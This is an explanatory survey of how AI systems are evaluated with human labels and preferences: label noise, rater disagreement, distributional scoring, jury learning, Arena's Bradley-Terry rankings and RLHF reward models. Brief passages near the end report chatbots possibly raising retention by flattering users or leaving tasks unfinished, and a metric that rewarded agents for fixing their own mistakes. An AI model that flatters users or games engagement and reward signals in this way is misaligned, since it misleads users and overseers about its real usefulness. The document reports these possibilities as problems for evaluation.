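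If two systems are 80% and 85% accurate and make errors independently, and each label is right 80% of the time, then using 900 labels to label 900 items once identifies the better system about 95% of the time. Using them to label 300 items three times does so about 89% of the time. Dorner and Hardt's proof that labelling more items once works better covers only large budgets, but they also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception beyond rounding error.

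The theorem applies to binary labels and assumes that a randomly chosen rater is more likely than not to be right about each item. It also requires labels to be at least as accurate on the items that only the better system gets right as on those that only the worse system gets right. Finally, voting must not improve the labels mainly on the items where the better system is right.

Errors in labels can make a worse system score higher than a better one. Suppose two systems sort reviews into positive and negative. Some raters take sarcastic reviews at face value, and the worse system has learned to do the same. On the 15% of reviews that only the better system gets right, each label has a 70% chance of being correct. On the 10% that only the worse system gets right, the chance is 90%. With one label per review, the better system's expected lead is 0.15 × 0.4 − 0.10 × 0.8 = −0.02. The worse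 system is therefore expected to score two points higher, and labelling more reviews only makes this wrong result more certain. With a majority vote of seven labels per review, the better system's expected lead is about 1.3 points. Voting corrects the ranking here because most raters recognise the sarcasm. If most of them missed it, more votes per review would increase the worse system's lead.

Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for evaluators who need to know a system's actual accuracy, and for cases where unlabelled items are expensive. If labels are right 80% of the time, a system that is truly 85% accurate will score about 71%. That score is useful for ranking the system but understates its accuracy. They also recommend first collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, to find out why raters disagree and improve the instructions.

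Other research seems to point the opposite way. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that the best number ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure. But several of their measures compare a system with the whole spread of raters' answers, which a single label cannot show. They also simulated each system as a pool of raters, so extra responses gave more information about the system as well, whereas Dorner and Hardt's systems give one fixed answer per item.

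The theorem assumes a newly drawn rater for every label, but real raters judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them. When Pandita and colleagues accounted for this in a set of social media comments that raters had judged in batches, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

Evaluators comparing many systems can also save labels by judging the leading systems more often than the weak ones. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) found that this approach ranked the top systems more accurately for the same budget in simulations with data from a large machine translation competition.

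### Scoring systems without a hard label

People often use Dawid and Skene's method to choose the most probable label for each item, which discards how probable that label was. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates error tables in much the same way but keeps the probabilities. If a response has an 80% chance of being correct, the system that wrote it gets 0.8 points instead of 1. On a three-level scale, "partly correct" might be worth half a point. The system's score is its average number of points per response.

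The aim is a ranking that would stay the same if the evaluators hired different raters. Bonagiri and colleagues tested ranking stability by repeatedly scoring systems with random subsets of the raters, using simulated data and four real datasets. The largest test of disagreement used MT-Bench, which has about 6,700 labels from 65 raters on responses by six chatbots. The smallest dataset, MSLR, had 78 labels from two experts on summaries of medical research.

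| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 3 labels per item: squared error in scores (×10⁻³) | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Simulation, 40% hostile raters: squared error in scores (×10⁻³) | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |
| Simulation, 40% hostile raters: ranking accuracy | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| MT-Bench: variation in rank (lower is more stable) | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
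| MSLR: variation in rank (lower is more stable) | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

Expected credit gave the most stable ranking on MT-Bench, but the benefit was modest. With all the raters included, every method ranked the six chatbots in the same order. On MSLR, expected credit was the least stable, probably because two raters and 39 summaries are too few to estimate error tables well. The other two datasets each compared only two systems, and every method ranked them the same way every time.

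The paper claims that expected credit consistently has less error than majority vote, but it had more in the simulation with three labels per item. Dawid and Skene's method had the least error in every simulated setting. In the simulations that varied the number of labels, it was also as stable as expected credit. So most of the benefit seems to come from the error tables, and little from keeping the probabilities.

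The MT-Bench result also depends on treating preferences as judgments of correctness. Raters had compared responses in pairs, and Bonagiri and colleagues counted a win as "correct", a tie as "partly correct" and a loss as "incorrect". A good response can lose to an excellent one and beat a poor one, so some of the disagreement would remain even if all 65 raters had identical tastes.

### When two raters are both right

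The comparison with thermometers fails when an item has more than one right answer, as with the request to pretend to be a database server. Dawid and Skene's model cannot represent this because it allows only one true label per item. If two equally reliable raters prefer different replies to that request, the model gives each reply a 50% probability of being the right one, just as it would for each diagnosis if two equally good radiologists disagreed about an X-ray.

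More raters would help with the X-ray, but they can make the result for the database request more misleading. Suppose 100 raters, each with an estimated accuracy of 80%, split 55 to 45. Each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by four, so from a margin of ten votes the model calculates odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, for the majority answer, even though people are almost evenly divided.

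The error tables further disadvantage people who often hold the minority view. Xu and Jurgens note that models of this kind attribute disagreement to unreliable raters rather than ambiguous items. If the restaurant inspector keeps giving low grades to food advice that everyone else likes, her table will mark her as harsh, and the calculation will discount her low grades even when she has good reasons for them.

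Methods that keep the full spread of answers avoid such a choice. A smaller change is to allow different groups to have different right answers. Xu and Jurgens describe a method, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate label for each demographic group while still accounting for individual raters' mistakes. This helps when the disagreement is between groups. But if two people from the same group read the database request differently, the method would still count one of them as wrong.

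## Disagreement as information worth keeping

When raters disagree, for example over how a chatbot should pretend to be a database server, some researchers would record the disagreement instead of resolving it. They want systems to learn how people's answers are distributed, and evaluators to check whether the systems have done so. Xu and Jurgens trace this view to a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who questioned whether there is a single truth behind the labels that online crowd workers produce. Federico Cabitza, Valerio Basile and a colleague set the view out formally in 2023 under the name perspectivism.

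*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the field its other common term, human label variation, which means disagreement among raters that reflects ambiguity or differing viewpoints rather than mistakes. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. She accepts single labels where nearly everyone agrees, such as on whether a photograph contains a bird. But *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study in which raters differed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

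### The case against a single label

Perspectivists argue that ambiguity is part of language, so better raters and clearer instructions cannot remove all of it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, give an example from natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence states that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second states that advances in electronics come in waves. Of 100 raters, 82 answered that the second sentence follows from the first, 17 answered that it might or might not be true, and one answered that it contradicts the first. The 17 raters' answer is reasonable because "generally" allows exceptions, and electronics could be one.

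Someone who wants a single label could add a rule to the instructions, for instance that "generally" means "always". Raters would then agree more, but their labels would show how well they followed the rule rather than how they understood the sentence. That is the right thing to measure for a company enforcing a written policy on hate speech, but a company that wants to know how readers will take a comment needs raters' own interpretations.

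Majority voting also removes minority readings, and hiring more raters makes this worse. Suppose 30% of a forum's users find a certain kind of comment offensive. A majority of five randomly chosen raters will call such a comment offensive about 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 raters less than 2% of the time. A system trained on the 25-rater labels would treat these comments as harmless to nearly everyone.

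The same groups may lose these votes repeatedly. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that combined labels agree disproportionately often with white raters. They also think practitioners confuse two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but, like the restaurant inspector, need not be prejudiced. For example, people from a community read its gang-related slang differently from academics, and the academics may be the ones who misunderstand it.

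A third argument is that a system should detect when people differ. Researchers often test whether a system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. Suppose 60% of people find each of 100 comments toxic. If the gold label is the majority view of a large group, it is "toxic" for all 100. A system that reports 60% confidence then looks badly underconfident, while one that reports 100% looks perfectly calibrated. For this reason, Plank and her colleagues object to measuring calibration against the majority.

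### Scoring a spread of answers

One alternative is to compare the label distribution that a system predicts with the one that evaluators observed. The simplest measure adds up the absolute errors:

D = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of raters who chose answer k and qₖ is the share that the system predicted. If raters split 60/40 and one system predicts 100/0, its error is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. A system that predicts 60/40 has an error of 0. Both systems favor the majority answer, so they would score the same against a single gold label.

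Many researchers use cross-entropy instead, which is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ. It penalises a system heavily for giving a low probability to an answer that many raters chose. For the same 60/40 split, using natural logarithms, the two measures give:

| Predicted split | Matches the majority | Summed absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | yes | 0.8 | infinite |
| 80/20 | yes | 0.4 | 0.778 |
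| 60/40 | yes | 0 | 0.673 |
| 40/60 | no | 0.4 | 0.754 |

Cross-entropy gives even a perfect prediction a score above zero when raters disagree. If they split 60/40, it also ranks a prediction of 40/60 ahead of 80/20, although both are off by 20 points and only 80/20 has the majority right. But cross-entropy is safer than absolute error when there are few raters. If evaluators ask one rater per item, every observed split is 100/0 or 0/100. On items where the population divides 60/40, a system that always predicts 100/0 will then have an average absolute error of 0.8, summed over both answers, while one that correctly predicts 60/40 will have 0.96. The correct prediction still gets the better cross-entropy score on average.

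Grades on a scale need a measure that accounts for the distance between them. The five raters of the leftovers reply gave it 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. One system predicts a 4 from everyone, and another predicts a 1 from everyone. Summed absolute error, which adds up the differences in the share of raters at each grade, is 1.6 for both. The Wasserstein distance multiplies each share of raters by the number of grades it must move to turn one distribution into the other, then adds the results. It is 1.4 for the first system and 2.4 for the second.

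The other way of scoring measures how well the system predicts each rater's own answer. This is stricter, because a system can predict the split correctly while being wrong about individual raters. If Ann, Ben and Carla call a comment toxic while Dev and Ewa do not, a system that predicts that only Carla, Dev and Ewa will call it toxic gets the 60/40 split exactly right but is wrong about four of the five raters.

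### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used both kinds of score. It was the third edition of Learning With Disagreements, which began in 2021. The organisers supplied four datasets, and 15 teams submitted predictions. In one of the two larger datasets, raters judged how sarcastic a reply was on a scale from 1 to 6. In the other, they judged whether replies on Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, were ironic. The two smaller datasets each had 500 items and the same four raters, who also explained their answers in writing. For one, they rated how close two questions were to meaning the same thing, on a scale from −5 to 5. For the other, they judged whether one sentence followed from another.

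The table gives the errors of the three best teams overall and of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or distribution. The distribution errors are not comparable between datasets.

| Dataset | Raters | Prediction | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | distribution | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | each rater | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
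| Irony | 506 | distribution | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Irony | 506 | each rater | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning | 4 | distribution | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Same meaning | 4 | each rater | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 4 | distribution | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Inference | 4 | each rater | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The results on irony are weak. Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that ignores both the text and the rater, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Its estimates of the share of raters who would see irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Systems did far better on the two small datasets, but there they had only four people to learn about. All three teams in the table also used the raters'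 written explanations, so their low error rates may not carry over to data without them.

All three teams predicted each rater's answers first, then added up the predictions to get the distribution. Opt-ICL filled its language model's prompt with as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit, and DeMeVa used ten per rater. Opt-ICL's team found that these examples greatly improved the predictions, while the rater's demographic details made almost no difference. Another team generated several candidate answers and selected the best, a technique that works well in mathematics but transferred poorly to this task. The competition didn't test the harder problem of predicting new raters, since every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data. A company that wants to predict how new users will react has no earlier answers to put in the prompt.

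### Training on the spread

*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of training methods, covering 14 methods, six datasets and six measures of performance. Some of the measures were new and based on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can belong partly to a category, so a comment that 60% of raters call toxic is 60% toxic. Training on the raters' separate answers or on the label distribution worked best across measures, and both did better than training a system directly to improve its score on the new measures.

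There is a mathematical reason to expect similar results from those two. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on the full distribution of raters' answers, p, with training on a single label drawn at random from those answers in each pass through the data. On a 60/40 item, the second method trains on one answer in about 60% of passes and the other in about 40%. Each step pushes the system's predicted probabilities, q, towards the label drawn, while the first method pushes them towards p. The average push is the same, but the second method is noisier.

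Keeping the full distribution of labels can also improve ordinary accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the effect of new labels on image classifiers from the effect of keeping the full distribution. In one set of tests, replacing the original labels with a new majority vote raised accuracy by 1 to 4%, and replacing the majority vote with the full distribution added about 4 to 6% more. The distribution seemed to help more when the images were more ambiguous.

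The evidence on minority groups is more limited. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compared majority-vote training with methods that preserve disagreement among annotators. Preserving disagreement made systems fairer, but only under certain configurations, so anyone who adopts these methods to protect a minority has to check that they do.

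### Choosing a jury

A label distribution does not settle what to do with a comment that 40% of people find toxic. A moderation system must leave it up or take it down. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a procedure that preserves individual views up to this point:

1. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge any new comment.
2. The developer composes a jury by setting aside seats for raters with particular characteristics.
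3. For each new comment, the system draws raters at random to fill the seats and predicts their votes. It repeats this many times with fresh draws.
4. The system averages the votes within each draw and reports the median of those averages, along with charts of how the jurors divided.

Suppose a forum removes comments that score above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raters who have experienced harassment would give one comment 3.5 on average, and other raters would give it 1.5. A jury with six members from each group would average 2.5, so the forum would remove the comment. If the jury instead had two members from the first group and ten from the second, the average would be 1.83 and the forum would keep it.

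Majority voting also involves such a choice, but leaves it to whoever signed up as a rater. A developer who composes a jury can publish the seat allocation, and users who think it unfair can argue for a different one. Fleisig and colleagues argue more generally that explicit decisions are easier to contest than ones that emerge from an average.

However, the jurors' votes are the model's predictions, made without the jurors ever seeing the comment. The irony results suggest how poor such predictions can be with hundreds of raters. Averaging twelve votes cancels some of the errors, but not those that the predictions share. If the model has not learned a new slang term, it will probably mispredict every juror's reaction to it.

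### Variation for its own sake

These methods use variation to improve predictions or decisions. Xu and colleagues make a broader case for keeping it in the data that developers use to teach chatbots which responses people prefer. They argue that variation in this data reflects the diversity of human values and that developers should preserve it as an end in itself, which would mean keeping it even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

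Xu and colleagues report that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and they attribute less than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. In one case they describe, two raters preferred different responses to a question about whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response answered no, and the other called the question open. Yet the major public preference datasets either have one rater per example or combine the raters' judgments into one label.

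Xu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit raters as a survey company would, with quotas for groups that tend to be underrepresented among volunteers, and publish each rater's answers. HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores, and the individual scores were added later. Xu and colleagues also recommend collecting several kinds of feedback, because a forced choice between two responses hides how strongly someone prefers one. They distinguish a tie, where raters agree that two responses are equally good, from variation, where raters pick opposite winners.

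There are strong reasons to record people's values faithfully, but they do not quite show that variation is valuable in itself. If the home cook learned that dangerous food can smell fine, she might lower her grade for the leftovers reply. The five raters would then disagree less, and nobody would have lost anything. People's considered views seem to be what deserves protection, and variation is worth preserving when those views differ.

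### Practical objections

The most obvious objection is the cost of collecting more labels. Dorner and Hardt showed that one label per item may be best for picking the better of two systems, but one label can't show how much people disagree about an item. Even five labels give only a rough estimate. If the population divides 60/40, the share observed among five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 takes about 100 raters. Xu and colleagues concede that their proposals require more money and computing. But part of the remedy is inexpensive, because many dataset makers already collect several labels per item and publish only the combined one. Plank asks them to release the separate labels, even if only for a small part of the data. She also hypothesizes that richer labels might let systems learn from fewer items.

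Small groups are harder to represent. If each item has five randomly chosen raters, a group that makes up 10% of raters will be missing from 59% of items. Jury learning cannot include a group on a jury if nobody from that group is in the dataset. Quotas help, and so does limiting how many items one person may label, which stops a few prolific raters from dominating. Many newer models also use one person's answers to improve their predictions about people who answer similarly. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that asking more of a small group can burden people who get no better service in return, and that detailed records threaten their privacy.

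Reserving seats by group also risks stereotyping, because a group's average is a poor guide to any one person's answers. In one study that Fleisig and colleagues cite, race helped predict how people label hate speech, but gender and education did not. Raters' social media use and whether they saw toxic online content as a problem helped a great deal. Opt-ICL's results also suggest that group membership is a poor guide to individual answers. When developers have a rater's past answers, they can use those and leave out demographic details. They usually have no past answers for new users, so they may again be tempted to guess from group membership.

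A product must usually give one answer. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues a binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting opinions. A chatbot could similarly give its best answer and mention that informed people disagree. It could also personalise its answers, but it might then repeat misinformation to users who already believe it. Developers would still have to decide which disagreements to respect, since raters may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat".

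Evaluating that one answer remains difficult. Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from variation still scored them against a single gold label. Fleisig and colleagues think this is partly because researchers have no other good way to score a single output. They point out that raters who choose different responses may want compatible things. If one rater prefers a response because it is concise and another prefers a different one because it is not discriminatory, a third response could be both. The leftovers reply could have been "Three to four days, then throw them out, even if they smell fine." That is short enough for the home cook and omits the advice the restaurant inspector objected to. The rater who thinks a helpful answer must be complete would probably still give it a 2.

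## Letting users' preferences decide

Someone has to confirm that the revised leftovers reply is better than the original, and many chatbot developers leave such judgments to their users. On this view, a good response is one that users choose over the alternatives. Evaluators then need no answer key and don't have to treat anyone's taste as a mistake. Users also know what they meant, which hired raters often have to guess, as with the request to pretend to be a database server.

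### How a public arena works

A public arena is a website where anyone can compare chatbots. The best known is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote, or "battle", goes like this:

1. A user types a prompt of their own.
2. The site sends it to two models and shows both responses without naming the models.
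3. The user votes for the response they prefer.
4. The site reveals the names and draws a new pair of models.

Arena ignores votes that users cast after seeing the models' names, so a company's reputation should not affect the ranking. By 22 November, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules for scoring models. To get a public score, a model must be available to the public and have at least 1,000 votes. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. Companies may also test several unreleased versions privately under code names, which lets them release only the best. Arena marks such a version's score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after its release. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI laboratories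 and other companies.

Arena leaves some votes out of its ranking. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, limits on very common prompts removed about 10% of votes in 2025, and a filter for users who tried to find out which model they were talking to removed up to 4%. Arena also drops votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. This catches users who click at random, but if applied strictly, it could also exclude people with unusual tastes.

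### From votes to scores

An arena can't rank models fairly by the share of votes they win, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

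The model can also compare two systems that users have never judged side by side. If A beats B two times out of three, its odds are 2 to 1. If B beats C at the same odds, the model multiplies the two odds and predicts that A will beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time.

Arena scores models on the same scale as chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A lead of D points gives a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). On 22 November 2026, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of second place and 26 points ahead of tenth. At those leads, users would prefer it to the second-place model in 51% of battles and to the tenth-place model in 54%.

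Chess federations update a player's rating after every game, partly because players improve. A fixed version of a language model does not improve, so Arena can fit its scores to all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that this method converges on the true scores, if they exist, while updating after each game does not.

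With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a model's score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place. Arena therefore also publishes the range of ranks each model could hold given all the models' margins of error, and counts two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

### Training on the same formula

Developers use the Bradley-Terry model in training as well. They collect pairwise preferences, which are judgements that one of two responses is better than the other, and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives a score r to any response y to a prompt x. For each pair, training reduces the loss

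−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))]

where y_w is the response that the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 2, it is 0.13. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score where a mathematics problem would use an answer key. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

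An arena gives each chatbot one score, while a reward model scores each response, including ones that no person has read. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 the site also began to offer rankings by reward models that it had built from millions of its users' preferences.

### What a score does with disagreement

Suppose 60% of users always prefer model A to model B and 40% always prefer B. A wins 60% of their battles, so its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. If instead every user chose A 60% of the time, the lead would also be about 70 points, because the calculation uses only the pooled share of votes.

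This still preserves more of the disagreement than Dawid and Skene's method, which can turn a 55 to 45 split among 100 raters into near-certainty that the majority is right. More battles between A and B would shrink the margin of error but leave A about 70 points ahead. Anyone who understands the scale can work out from that gap that users choose B 40% of the time, but not whether the same users always choose B.

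The difference matters to a company that could offer both models. If users have fixed preferences, giving each person their favourite would satisfy everybody, while offering only A would disappoint 40%. If everyone wavers, nobody has a favourite. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases, because users with fixed preferences would always repeat their choice, while wavering users would repeat it only 52% of the time. Pooled votes also don't show whether the 40% are on one side of a political divide, so some methods count each side's approval separately.

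### The Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a more general result about how the Bradley-Terry model handles disagreement. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the person is or which instructions they followed. When there is hidden context and every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them.

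For example, suppose 60% of users rank three models in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C in direct comparisons. But B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C, and the Bradley-Terry model puts B about 53 points ahead of A. If the arena retired C, A would lead B by 70 points. Putting B first is defensible, since it is everyone's first or second choice while 40% of users like A least. But B's lead does not mean that most users prefer it to A.

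The example also shows why voters may lie. If the 60% who prefer A falsely voted for C over B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Voting this way is harder in Arena's anonymous battles, because a voter has to recognise the models.

Pairwise votes also don't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose the information slightly annoys 80% of users, reducing their benefit by 1 unit each, and is worth 20 units to each of the other 20%. Including it would benefit users by an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of votes go to responses without it, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

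Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also showed that the ordinary method ranks options correctly if, roughly, people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every option. This condition may hold for small differences in taste, but it fails for the grant, which matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. The researchers also note that giving more weight to strong feelings has dangers, because it favours people with extreme preferences.

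### How much usefulness the votes can miss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the winner of such a vote can fall short of the option with the highest average benefit. In their model, each user values each option between 0 and 1 and votes according to a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own values. A parameter β controls how reliably users vote for the option they value more. With β = 5, a user who finds one response perfect and the other useless picks the better one 99% of the time. If the two values differ by only 0.1, the user picks the better one 62% of the time.

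Suppose one chatbot has a value of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest, while each of its rivals has a value of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for everyone else. If the minority votes for the first chatbot 99% of the time and the majority votes for it 38% of the time, it wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about half, of its battles against each rival. A leaderboard would show a tie, even though the first chatbot's average value is 0.20 and each rival's is 0.08. A user in the minority has ten times as much at stake as one in the majority, but their votes are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 12). Because the majority is four times as large, the two groups' votes cancel out.

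When β is 5, each user votes once and there are many options, no counting method can guarantee a choice whose average value is more than about 40% of the best available. Gölz and colleagues could guarantee only about 16% for the Borda count. These are worst cases, and real leaderboards could be much closer to the best choice. Gölz and colleagues also warn that the result can get far worse if an arena picks its pairs unevenly, for instance by showing new and highly ranked models more often. Arena gives less weight to the kinds of battles that occur often, which should reduce that problem, but its scores still don't measure how much each voter cared.

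For training, Gölz and colleagues found that the loss from RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the chatbot tends to write before this training. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case result any method can achieve. The two papers, both co-written by Haghtalab, suggest that developers should keep collecting comparisons of their current chatbot's responses instead of relying on old comparisons.

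Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to recover some of the information that a single score loses. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response, which is wide when people's choices are hard to predict from the text. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons favoured the more helpful response and half the less harmful one, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. Using the bottom of the new model's range as the score reduced this to 13.4%. The new model picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The range can therefore indicate a conflict between criteria, but the developer still has to decide which criterion to prioritise.

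### Length and formatting

Users' choices also depend on how a response looks. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the arena, introduced an adjustment called style control. It covers the length of each response and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + Σₖ γₖdₖ))

Here dₖ is the difference between the two responses on feature k, such as length, and γₖ is the effect of that feature on votes. The computer estimates γₖ along with the scores. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but A always writes twice as much and wins 60% of their battles. The plain formula would put A 70 points ahead. If battles between other models show that users choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when it is twice as long, the new formula attributes the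 70 points to length and gives A and B the same score.

When Arena applied this adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena later tested a version that also covers emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival arena that also uses style control. But in August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted formula for chatbots that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

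The same technique can correct for other influences. Since March 2026 Arena has turned some conversations with a single model into battles partway through. Users in these battles favoured the response on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies also had an advantage. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these effects.

These corrections cannot fully separate style from substance. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains a necessary warning, and adjusting for word count treats both cases the same way. If the extra words are usually useful, the adjustment penalises models for being useful. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that quality is whatever users choose, since some users prefer an answer because it has a clear numbered list. Arenas let users decide and then discount some of their reasons, which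 requires a view about which reasons should count. Publishing scores with and without the adjustment at least lets readers see how much that view affects the results.

### Ratings, A/B tests and retention

A company with its own chatbot can also learn from users without showing them two responses. The simplest way is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. But few people click them, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

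In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users a new version of the chatbot and the rest the old one, then compares what the two groups do. A common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a week or a month. Suppose 40% of 100,000 users return to the old version and 40.5% of another 100,000 return to the new one. If the versions were equally good at retaining users, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Because the company assigned the versions at random, it can be fairly confident that the new one caused the increase.

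The increase is harder to interpret. People may return because the chatbot is useful, because it flatters them, or because it leaves their tasks unfinished. Shorter-term signals are ambiguous too, since a user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Arena ran into this problem with Agent Arena, a ranking it launched in June 2026 for systems that carry out tasks such as editing files. The ranking uses signs such as whether people download the result, ask the system to try again or express disapproval. One of its measures originally recorded whether a system fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a system that got everything right the first time earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to earn it. The data were accurate, but they didn't show what Arena wanted to know. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to judge every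 turn of the conversation.

### Errors that users do not notice

Users cannot penalise an error they don't notice. The home cook gave the original leftovers reply a 5, and in an arena she would probably have voted for it over a duller reply that warned her not to judge the food by its smell.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides direct evidence that presentation affects how accurate people think an answer is. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write responses in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowd workers marked with those found in their own more careful check. The crowd workers were less likely to spot factual errors in the more assertive responses. This is stronger evidence for the objection than the effect of formatting on arena votes, because people can like a tidy list without believing it more.

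A small group of well-informed voters may not be enough to correct the result. Suppose 10% of users recognise a dangerous error and always vote against it, while the other 90% prefer the confident, mistaken answer 60% of the time. The correct answer gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46% of the votes and loses. It wins only if more than one user in six recognises the error.

Defenders of arenas reply that many users can check the answers they get. About a third of the text votes that Arena (2026) had counted by 22 November, or 3,086,586 votes, concerned software and IT, where a user can often run the code. Since November 2025 Arena has also published a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity. People who write such prompts probably know more about the subject than most, although a student can paste in an exam question without being able to judge the answer.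 Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply. This is encouraging, but voters who share a misconception would also separate models sharply.

The defenders also point out that answer keys contain errors and cover only questions that somebody thought to write down. Arena's prompts come from people who want to know or do something, and new ones arrive every day, so a model cannot do well by memorising a fixed set of answers.

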